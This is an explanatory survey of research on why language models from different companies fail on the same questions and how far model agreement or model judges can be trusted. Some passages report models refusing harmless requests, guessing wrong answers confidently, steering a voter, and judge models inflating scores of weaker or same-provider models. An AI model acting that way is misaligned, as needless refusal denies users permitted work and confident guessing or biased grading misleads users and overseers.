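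Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 took the test. On number puzzles, performance dropped by 45% when complexity rose from 3 to 9. In a biology task, the models had to find organisms that share a genetic pattern despite belonging to separate branches of a family tree. Accuracy dropped by 93% when the number of such organisms rose from 5 to 20. Performance declined even when the total number of items stayed the same, and neither longer reasoning nor worked examples prevented the decline.

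John (2026), in *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks*, quotes Marinka Zitnik, the study's senior author, as saying that the models "do not fail at random". The results support this claim for kinds of problem, but they are weaker evidence that the models fail on the same individual problems, because models with very low scores must share many failures. After a 93% drop, accuracy can be at most 7%. If that is the average for the three models, they must all have failed on the same 79% or more of the hardest biology questions, even if their mistakes were unrelated. Comparing the models at medium complexity, where each still solves about half the questions, would better show whether they struggle with the same ones.

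### What do newer models leave unsolved?

Newer models have replaced most of the models in these studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. ORCA's scores are especially dated because more than two-thirds of the errors were in calculation or rounding, and a model that can run code avoids most of these.

The mathematics results are also less current than the list of models suggests, because Chen left out versions that reason at length before answering. The best of the 67 models solved only 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while DeepSeek-R1, an older model that does reason at length, had already scored 97.3% on the full set in January 2025. DeepSeek-R1 therefore failed 13 or 14 of the 500 problems on average. Unless the two tests graded answers differently, it must have solved at least a few of the 17 problems that Chen's models failed every time.

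Better scores don't necessarily mean less overlap among the failures that remain. One can check this by taking the items that the best model in a group fails and counting how many of them every other model fails too. Chen's figures give these counts:

| Test | Models | Items the best model failed | Of these, failed by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of four older tests | 15 | 37 of 480 | 16 (43%) |
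| MATH-500 | 67 | 54 of 330 | 17 (31%) |
| Contest programming | 18 | 11 of 63 | 5 (45%) |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 15 | 30 of 200 | 6 (20%) |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 20 of 130 | 0 |

On the mix of older tests, the best model was right 92% of the time, but for 43% of the questions it missed, no other model had the right answer either. Failures therefore still overlap on a nearly solved test, as we would expect from the ten-step example. Errors in the answer key would also make models appear to fail together, and they matter most on old tests with high scores. Such errors are less likely to explain the programming result, but that result is based on only 11 failures.

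Stronger models can also avoid faults that weaker models share. In one of the problems that Nogueira and colleagues examined, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs, and four models had written 209 of them. The strongest models didn't make this mistake, and their failures generally overlapped less with those of other models. On knowledge tests, by contrast, more accurate models agree more on their errors. This may be because many of the shared programming faults were simple enough for better models to avoid, while the knowledge questions that accurate models still get wrong tend to have one tempting wrong answer.

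Chen has released every model's result on every problem, so researchers could give the 17 mathematics and five programming problems to current reasoning models several times each. If different models still failed, their written work would show whether they went wrong at the same step.

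## Where do models from different providers differ most?

Coming from the same company makes two models only slightly more likely to give the same wrong answer on a knowledge test (2.2 percentage points on HELM). Companies may differ more in what their models do when several responses are possible: which value they put first, when they refuse, and when they admit that they don't know. Models differ widely in all three, but two models from one company, or even one model at two settings, can differ about as much as models from competing companies.

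### Choosing between two values

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' values. A model specification, or spec, is a company's description of how its models should behave. Zhang and colleagues looked for requests on which a spec gives no clear guidance.

The researchers started from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 write requests that force a choice between the two values. The models also wrote two variants of each request, in which the user leans strongly towards one value or the other. In one example, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs,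 with no caveats. After they removed refusals and unfinished attempts, the researchers had over 410,000 requests, of which about 300,000 were distinct enough to draw different responses.

Twelve models then answered: five Claude models, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from extreme opposition to a value (0) to extreme favour (6), with a separate scale for each of the two values. An automated grader placed every reply on both scales. The disagreement score is:

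disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores, one for each value

Zhang and colleagues classed disagreement of 1.5 or more as high. Twelve models reach 1.5 if six of them score 1 and six score 4. If eleven score 3 and one scores 6, the result is only 0.83, so a single outlier of that size isn't enough.

More than 220,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least two models. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so this count can be high even if most models agree. More than 70,000 requests divided most of the models, which is under a quarter of the total, even though every request was meant to force a conflict.

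Models from the same company often disagreed too. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 43,960 requests with high disagreement across all twelve models, 26,295 with high disagreement among OpenAI's five, and 20,790 among the five Claude models. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini differed widely on 21,953 requests. The groups differ in size, so these counts don't show whether disagreement is greater within companies or between them.

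To see which values each family favoured, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Opus list the values that each model expressed distinctively in the high-disagreement cases. They sorted these into 26 categories:

| Models | Values they expressed more often |
|---|---|
| Claude | Ethical responsibility; intellectual integrity |
| OpenAI | Efficient use of resources; professional and technical excellence |
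| Gemini and Grok | Emotional depth; critical thinking |

Other values, including business effectiveness, did not vary clearly by company, though some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others.

This method exaggerates the contrast between families because it uses only requests on which the models disagreed and describes only what is distinctive about each reply. It also includes only one model each from Google and xAI, so it can't show whether other models from those companies share the same traits.

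### When disagreement points to unclear rules

A clear rule should make some responses acceptable and others not. The more varied the responses to a request, the more likely at least one complies. If varied responses all break the rules, the rules may be flawed.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's spec, the only detailed one then public. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document and judged replies from the five OpenAI models. A reply failed if at least two of the three judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table is based on 1,000 requests, and the last column follows from the other two:

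| Requests | At least one model fails | All five fail | All five fail, if at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% | 5% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% | 6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% | 6% |

All five OpenAI models failed together 4.6 times as often on requests they disagreed on as on random ones. The rate of all five failing together rose from 0.7% on the requests they disagreed on least to 9.7% on those they disagreed on most, over 13 times as high. The paper's headline figure of 5 to 13 times comes from these two comparisons.

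The last column of the table weakens the argument somewhat. Disagreement makes it much more likely that at least one model fails, but it hardly changes the chance that the other four fail once one has. Joint failures therefore increase mostly because these requests cause more failures of every kind. Some of these requests may simply be hard to answer well.

Individual cases give better evidence that the rules are at fault. OpenAI's spec has one rule to assume users have good intentions and another that restricts information that could cause harm. When a user asks for something useful in research but possibly dangerous, answering can break the second rule and refusing can break the first. In another case, two models took opposite sides on whether a business should charge less in poorer regions. Both gave reasonable arguments but broke a rule about being objective, and neither necessarily misunderstood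 the request.

The judges also interpreted the spec differently. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of replies, compared with the 51% to 54% expected by chance given their flagging rates. One reply outlined a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. o3 accepted it because it contained no false statements, while Claude flagged it for the omission. If one judge's flag is enough for a reply to fail, all five OpenAI models fail on 49.4% of the high-disagreement requests instead of 9.7%.

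This argument applies best to models that follow the same document. Models from two companies can disagree even when both companies' documents are clear, because the rules in them differ.

Models can agree with each other and still break their rules. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation because, under the spec, models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion and may fulfill a comparable request from a tobacco company. Many people would still consider the refusal sensible.

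### Refusals and lone dissenters

Models also differ in how they refuse. On the requests that divided all twelve models, o3 refused flatly much more often than the others, while Claude models tended to explain their refusals or suggest an alternative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied less than 10% of the time. OpenAI's models gave especially curt refusals on chemical risks, and Claude 4 Opus did so on biological risks.

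Some of these differences come from software around the model. Anthropic had given Claude 4 Opus an additional filter for dangerous biology. The filter also blocked harmless requests, such as one for a study plan in synthetic biology, so Opus's responses often differed from Claude 4 Sonnet's. In another case, the larger models refused to write code using "unsafe", an ordinary feature of the Rust programming language, while smaller versions treated the request as harmless. A user can therefore sometimes avoid a mistaken refusal by choosing another model from the same company.

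Zhang and colleagues also counted outliers, which are replies whose scores differ by at least 4 points from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most. For instance, Grok 4 told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris, and three Claude models declined to write a letter in the voice of a user's late father.

This count is biased against models that were their company's only entry in the test, such as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If four Claude models give similar replies, at most eight other models can differ from them, which is too few to make any of the four an outlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's high count is stronger evidence of a real difference, because its replies often differed from those of the other Claude models too.

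### How context changes moral judgement

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) measured how 22 models respond when a moral dilemma changes slightly. They used 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law". To each dilemma they added one of three details: the benefits of breaking the rule, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship with the person affected. For example, a stranger who needs smuggled medicine might become the smuggler's child.

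Each model answered every version 60 times, with three wordings and both orders of the options. The table shows the results for 108 dilemmas that had all three variations. The last three columns give the average change, in percentage points, in how often models chose to break the rule:

| Company | Models | Breaks the rule in the original | Benefits stated | Suffering described | Closer relationship |
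|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 46.7% | +9.5 | +6.9 | +7.2 |
| Meta | 4 | 46.5% | +8.4 | +4.0 | +4.9 |
| Mistral | 4 | 42.7% | +13.0 | +6.9 | +4.5 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 36.3% | +12.9 | +5.8 | +3.1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 33.5% | +7.7 | +7.2 | +5.8 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 29.2% | +10.1 | +8.2 | +6.7 |

On average, every company's models moved towards breaking the rule. The companies differed more in how often their models broke the rule to begin with.

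Based on the averages and the published spread within each company, the company accounts for 44% to 52% of the variation between models in the original dilemmas, depending on which formula for the standard deviation Sauter and Schirmer used. For the three changes, it accounts for only 13% to 22%. Randomly sorting 22 unrelated models into six groups of these sizes would account for 24% on average. Company therefore seems to matter for how strictly a model follows rules, but there is no sign that it matters for how much context sways the model. Models from the same company can differ widely. When the dilemma stated the benefits, the average change for Anthropic's three models was 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 7.8.

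Even the difference in strictness may not be due to company policy alone. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were all proprietary, while most of the others were small downloadable models, some from 2023. At most companies, newer models also tended to follow rules more strictly. Sensitivity to context rose in newer models from Meta and DeepSeek but fell in newer ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the effect of a model's generation depends on its provider. The study included no Google or xAI models.

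The increase in rule-breaking when the relationship was closer varied more across rules than across companies. It averaged 2.7 points in dilemmas about deception and 15.7 in those about depriving someone of pleasure, compared with 3.1 to 7.2 across companies. Some rules had only a few dilemmas, so the extremes are uncertain.

Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. A closer relationship swayed people most (12.2 points) and stated benefits swayed them least (8.3 points), whereas stated benefits had the largest effect on most of the models. On this point, models from different companies are more like each other than like people.

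### When to guess

The clearest differences in policy concern what models do when they don't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall, without search tools or supplied documents, that the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs on new models. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, the "hallucination rate" is:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

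The rate leaves out every question that the model answers correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gives 10 wrong answers and declines the other 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%, although only 10% of its replies are wrong.

Results depend on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The rates in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October:

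| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% | 65–79% | 12–21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy is calculated from its rate and its net score of 48, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The range for GPT-6.2 Astra is based on its second place in the accuracy ranking, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

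A model with a low rate isn't necessarily accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, but its published scores imply a rate of roughly 57%.

The rate also depends on more than policy. A wrong date counts the same whether the model was confident in it or made it up, and lucky guesses count as correct answers. A cautious policy can lower accuracy, because some of the guesses a model withholds would have been right.

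Differences in how often models guess can protect users even when neither model knows the answer. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 can't answer any of 100 questions, and each gives wrong answers at its usual rate for questions it can't answer. GPT-6.2 Astra gives 59 wrong answers and Claude Opus 5.5 gives 50, so both are wrong on between 9 and 50 of the questions. If Gemini 4 Argon replaces GPT-6.2 Astra, both models are wrong on at most 4. This pair knows no more than the first, but at least one of the two avoids a wrong answer on at least 96 of the questions.

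These rates can change a lot between a company's releases. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*. Gemini 3 Pro was also the most accurate model at the time, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, so it combined wide knowledge with a strong tendency to guess. Less than a year later, Google's models had the lowest rates. OpenAI's rate at max effort fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

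Results also depend on the test version and effort setting. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model a rate of 15% at high effort. Its rate fell to 4% in version 1.1 of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 11% at high effort and 4% at medium.

### Provider, generation or item?

The studies of value conflicts, moral dilemmas and guessing rates don't separate how much of the variation comes from the provider, the model generation and the item, so these factors can't be ranked by importance from them. The same is true for ambiguous requests and multi-step problems, where comparisons between providers mostly use average scores or how often pairs of models fail together.

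Average refusal rates and scores can't show whether two companies' models refuse the same requests or make the same errors. Separating differences between companies from differences between model generations requires replies to the same items from several generations of models at each of several companies, preferably with repeated runs. Sauter and Schirmer have released their data, which would support part of this analysis.

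Different tests measure policy and ability, so it is also hard to tell which differs more between providers. AA-Omniscience could put them on the same scale, because it records both whether a model attempted a question and whether its answer was right. Researchers could calculate error consistency twice for each pair of models, once for which questions they attempt and once for which they answer correctly. If models from different providers overlap less in the questions they attempt than in the questions they answer correctly, policy is the larger difference, at least for factual questions.

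## Why would separately built models fail in the same places?

Companies build their models separately but use similar data and methods. They first train a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. They then tune it on example conversations and people's ratings of its replies, which is called post-training. Models could acquire the same mistakes at either stage, from one another's outputs, or from an earlier model they were all built on. Most of the evidence is correlational because outsiders can compare finished models but can seldom retrain one with a single change to its data or training method.

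### Overlapping training text

The large providers all train their models on much of the public web. If many web pages repeat a false claim, every model that learns from them becomes more likely to repeat it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes how models copy errors this way and notes that post-training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Models can also be misled by true statements. For example, advice about covering 50 metres nearly always favours walking, which may be why so many models gave that answer to the car-wash question.

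If overlapping text causes shared failures, models trained on different text should share fewer of them. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) reports that, among small, early language models, pairs pretrained on different text failed on different examples more often than pairs pretrained on the same text. But each same-text pair was two tuned versions of one pretrained network, so the two models shared much more than their text.

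Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining from those of later tuning. They measured 32 cognitive biases, which are tendencies to let an irrelevant detail affect a decision. For example, asking "Do you intend to allocate more than 74%?" before asking for a percentage can raise the answer. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination.

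The resulting models' biases were more alike when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared instruction data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. These scores are all low, so the groups overlapped a lot. Tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. The experiment shows that pretraining matters, but it doesn't show that the pretraining text is the reason, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size.

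### Similar architectures and objectives

Most current language models are transformers, and nearly all learn by predicting the next word. Song and colleagues cite research that traces some failures to this architecture and training method. Most transformers process each word using only the words before it, which may make a model sensitive to the order of information regardless of the text it learned from. Next-word training may also favour completing a familiar pattern over working through a problem.

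If architecture is an important cause of shared failures, networks of different designs should make different mistakes even when they learn from the same text. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) came close to testing this in a controlled experiment, reported in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained 18 small models of three designs (a transformer, a state-space model and a recurrent network) on the same text in the same order. From step 80 of 4,000 in training onwards, the probabilities the models assigned to words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between designs.

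This suggests that models can behave alike without sharing an architecture. All 18 models shared the same text and next-word objective, so either or both could explain the similarity. However, Michaelov and colleagues measured word predictions, not mistakes. Three simple properties, including how common a word is, explained up to 98% of the variation in those predictions. Any competent model usually gives "the" a higher probability than "aquarium", so two models can have highly correlated predictions and still fail on different questions.

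Hugging Face models with the same architecture make the same errors more often than models with different architectures. This is only correlational evidence that architecture causes the shared errors, because many models with the same architecture were also derived from the same pretrained model.

### Similar feedback and tuning

Companies often have people compare a model's replies, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. If raters at several companies prefer confident answers, those companies' models may all learn to guess. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that such training could make models' forecasts err in similar ways, but does not test the idea.

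If this account is right, models should share more mistakes after tuning than before. Goel and colleagues found higher CAPA scores among instruction-tuned models, which fits this account. But base models may be less certain of their answers, and uncertainty alone lowers CAPA.

Itzhak and colleagues' experiment is evidence against instruction data as the main source of shared biases. The original tuning moved OLMo to −0.32 and T5 to 0.50 on one measure of whether believable conclusions sway a model's logic. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most models' biases kept the direction typical of their pretrained model. The experiment did not include training on human ratings, so it can't rule that out as a cause.

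Tuning can also produce failures that differ between companies. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn accidental patterns from the separate datasets that developers combine. For example, if most questions in a certain format have false premises, a model may learn to reject true statements in that format. The researchers found unintended behaviours of this general kind in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3. Two companies' models would share such a failure only if their datasets happened to contain the same pattern.

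### Learning from another model's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the student copies mistakes as well as skills, it should share more errors with its teacher than an otherwise identical model trained without a teacher.

Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, can lead models to share mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared 30 student-teacher pairs of models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. In every pair, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same student trained alone. Students of two different designs made almost the same predictions after learning from the same teacher. The distilled students also made far fewer mistakes on the background jets that their teachers had classified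 correctly, so distillation can make a model more accurate while making its remaining errors less independent of other models' errors.

For language models, the training method affects which errors a student picks up. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs, a mistake that the students almost never made. The students then wrote their own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each word fragment. The researchers compared two standard training objectives, forward KL and reverse KL. If q is the teacher's probability of making the error and p is the student's, the student's tendency to make it initially changes in proportion to:

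forward KL: q − p

reverse KL: p(1 − p) × (logit q − logit p)

Here logit x is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the push towards the error is nearly 50 times stronger under forward KL than under reverse KL. After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05. Li and colleagues stress that the formula correctly predicts which method transmits the error but not how fast.

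Distilling with reverse KL delayed the error more than it prevented it. Over 210 steps, three of eight students in one model family came to make the error as often as the teacher. Students in that family that already made it in as little as 0.11% of their outputs reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. Distillation can therefore turn a weak tendency that two models share into an error they both make often.

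A company that uses a rival's model usually sees only the text it produces, not its full probabilities. The closest match in the experiment is ordinary training on the teacher's text, and students trained this way made the error about as often as their teachers did. Removing wrong answers from that text may not stop students from picking up a teacher's weaknesses. In a controlled comparison of three teachers, *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) found that students inherited a teacher's difficulty in recovering from misleading reasoning even when the training data contained no errors.

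How much companies distill each other's models is disputed. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). At talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). The practice is common and not inherently illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. One unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

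Neither account is evidence about shared mistakes. If a company distilled a particular American model, its model should share more unusual wrong answers with that model than with others of similar accuracy. Even that pattern would not prove distillation, because both models may have learned the same answers from the web.

### Undisclosed common ancestry

Two products with different names can also run on the same model, or on slightly altered copies of it. Such products should share even arbitrary mistakes. This could explain why Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

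Distillation seems a less likely explanation, because the student model would have had to copy nearly every one of about 3,100 wrong answers. A mix-up in the leaderboard's records is also possible. The match alone can't establish a common origin, but the companies could settle this by stating where the models came from.

A few near-duplicate models can also make a whole group look more alike. After adjusting for overall skill and guessing, Ali found only a slight tendency for 24 models to get certain groups of questions right or wrong together, and traced part of it to two pairs of near-duplicate models.

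### Similar internal representations

As a model reads a text, each layer of its network produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text. Researchers can compare models by checking which texts have similar activations in each one. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares 24 downloadable models from five companies this way, using 2,048 web texts.

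For one text, about ice climbing, seven of the ten other texts with the most similar activations were the same in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. Two random sets of ten would share about 0.05 texts on average. The match appeared between layers about a third and half of the way through the two networks, and later layers agreed on a different set of closest texts. All pairs of models were more alike at corresponding depths than elsewhere.

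Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, studied programs that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They trained a translator between two programs' embeddings without showing it any text embedded by both. For most pairs of programs, more than 90% of the translated embeddings were closer to the correct embedding than to any other in a set of about 8,000. The method was much less reliable on medical records, where the success rate for one pair fell to 1%.

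Models' internal representations are similar, but in fewer respects than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes. It holds that capable models converge on one shared representation of the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can score as more similar simply because of their size. Once the scores were corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different models still represented the same items as close neighbours, but not at the same distances.

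Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations may help explain correlated errors. For example, two models might both represent a trick question much like the ordinary question it resembles, and so answer the ordinary question instead. But similar representations would also help models get the same questions right. Neither Wolfram and Schein nor Jha and colleagues counted errors.

Gorbett and colleagues tested the connection more directly by comparing the models' yes-or-no answers with predictions that classifiers made from the models' activations. If shared errors arose only when a model turned its activations into an answer, errors should have been less correlated between models for the classifiers than for the answers. Instead, the correlation was 0.28 for one type of classifier and 0.25 for the answers, a difference within the margin of error. For another type of classifier,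 it was 0.12 higher than for the answers, though training both models' classifiers on the same examples may account for about 0.04 of that.

Models' shared errors are therefore present in their activations, at least in the final layer, which Gorbett and colleagues used. This evidence is correlational and doesn't show that similar representations caused the errors, because the same training text could have produced both.

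### Mistakes that people also make

Some shared failures may come more from how everyday reasoning works than from how companies build models. On this view, people and models both match a situation to familiar patterns, and go wrong when a pattern doesn't apply.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and language models the same short problems about everyday events. In one, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and they must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The official answer is "colder", but both people and models often chose "warmer". Irrelevant details had large effects. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% of people answered correctly, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

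Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched people, tended to do poorly on the same kinds of problem as they did. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, its results had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. That figure is higher than is typical because the model was chosen for its fit, and the match on individual problems was only moderate. Studdiford and Lupyan report similar patterns across 46 models, though their methods section gives the number as 25.

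When people in a second group saw problems again, those who had been wrong the first time tended to be wrong again, and some defended their answers, so carelessness alone does not explain the mistakes. Those who defended their answers may have been right to do so, since a reader can reasonably assume that a story mentions the stove because Ali is heating the soup. In such cases, people and models may share an interpretation that is wrong according to the answer key.

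Stronger models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 71% for people, because these models avoided many human mistakes. Human-like reasoning is also a poor explanation for models' failures on the car-wash question, which most people answered correctly. In Kohli's study, disagreement among people accounted for little of the correlation between models' errors.

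Studdiford and Lupyan also disabled parts of the models that responded mainly to content, such as whether the text mentioned a painting or a mountain. This reduced the match between the models' answers and people's more than disabling parts that responded to abstract relations such as "north of". The result supports their view that pattern matching produces the human-like answers. But disabling the content-sensitive parts also lowered the models' accuracy more, so general damage may explain some of the weaker match. The result doesn't show where the patterns came from, but models learn from text that people write and may have picked up human habits of reasoning from it.

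### What controlled training could settle

A controlled training run changes one ingredient and keeps the rest the same. The causes differ in how far researchers have done this:

| Proposed cause | Run that would test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping text | Same network design, different text | Correlational for shared errors |
| Similar architecture | Same text, different designs | Controlled, but for word predictions only |
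| Human feedback | Different pretrained models, with the same or different raters | Correlational |
| Distillation | Same student, with and without the teacher | Controlled |
| Undisclosed ancestry | None needed if developers disclose it | Correlational |
| Similar representations | Same text, with training that makes activations more or less alike | Correlational |
| Human patterns of reasoning | Text with and without typical human mistakes | Correlational |

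Cost is the main obstacle to experiments on pretraining. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes running many small experiments within a single training run, after checking that they don't affect one another. Researchers could use this approach to study shared errors by planting one set of false claims in model A's training text, a second set in model B's, and a third in both. The difference in joint failures between the third set and the other two would measure how much overlapping text contributes to shared errors. This is feasible for small models, but post-training might remove some planted errors, so researchers would need to test the models again after tuning.

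## Can agreement among models be trusted as a check?

Agreement between models usually makes an answer more likely to be right, but by much less than if their errors were independent. The benefit depends on how often the models give the same wrong answer. In some conditions, a unanimous panel is less reliable than one of its members.

### Condorcet's theorem and its premises

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. For an odd number of voters n:

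probability of a correct majority = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The result rises with n and approaches 1.

Models can violate the assumption of independence even if they never communicate, as can programs written by separate teams. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared method.

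Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no items. In one case, the errors are independent. In the other, 10% of items mislead every model, and each model errs independently on the rest with probability 1/9, so its overall error rate is still 20%.

| Models | Majority wrong, independent | Majority wrong, with traps | Unanimous answer wrong, independent | Unanimous answer wrong, with traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
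| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 1.5% | 13.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% | under 0.001% | 24.3% |

If 10% of items are traps, to which every model gives the same wrong answer, adding models can't bring the majority's error rate below 10%. It also makes unanimous answers less trustworthy, because the models agree unanimously less often on ordinary items but still always agree on traps. When all nine models agree, they are wrong more often than a single model is. When at least one of the nine dissents, the item can't be a trap, and the majority is right 99.8% of the time. The effect is usually weaker in practice, because models seldom all give the same wrong answer to a real trap.

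The majority in this example still improves as the group grows. This fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's (2012) revised theorem that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate the error rate that remains however many equally accurate models vote:

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

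One study estimated the tetrachoric correlation between models' errors from 174,384 votes by 28 models on four tasks, such as deciding whether a program works or whether evidence supports a claim. The correlation averaged about 0.6 among downloadable models from different families. At that correlation, if each model is right 80% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong on about 14% of items, even with infinitely many models.

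Repeated votes from one model help even less. The median correlation between these votes was 1.00, and taking a majority of three barely reduced the loss from wrong decisions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a similar result for a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

Independent models should disagree fairly often, so too little disagreement can be a warning sign. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) consider 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers disagree with it in about 61% of cases. If models disagree much less often than their accuracy predicts, their errors may be correlated, although the questions may also have been mostly easy.

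### When one model marks another

If a judge model without an answer key accepts an answer whenever it would have given the same one, then:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of items on which both give the same wrong answer − share that only the other model gets right

Suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and no others. A stronger model gets all 80 right and another 15. When the judge and either model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

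| Model | Truly right | Right and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60 | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Stronger | 95 | 80 | 3 | 83 |

The judge's scores shrink the gap between the two models from 35 points to 11. The judge marks the weaker model's wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes, and it can't credit the stronger model for correct answers that the judge itself would get wrong.

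Kim and colleagues found this pattern on the HELM leaderboard when they used the answers of each provider's most accurate model as the answer key. Every judge inflated the scores of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider, and lowered the scores of stronger ones. The judging was simulated, since the judges never read the other models' answers. A judge that read them might notice a mistake, or might accept one because it came with a confident explanation.

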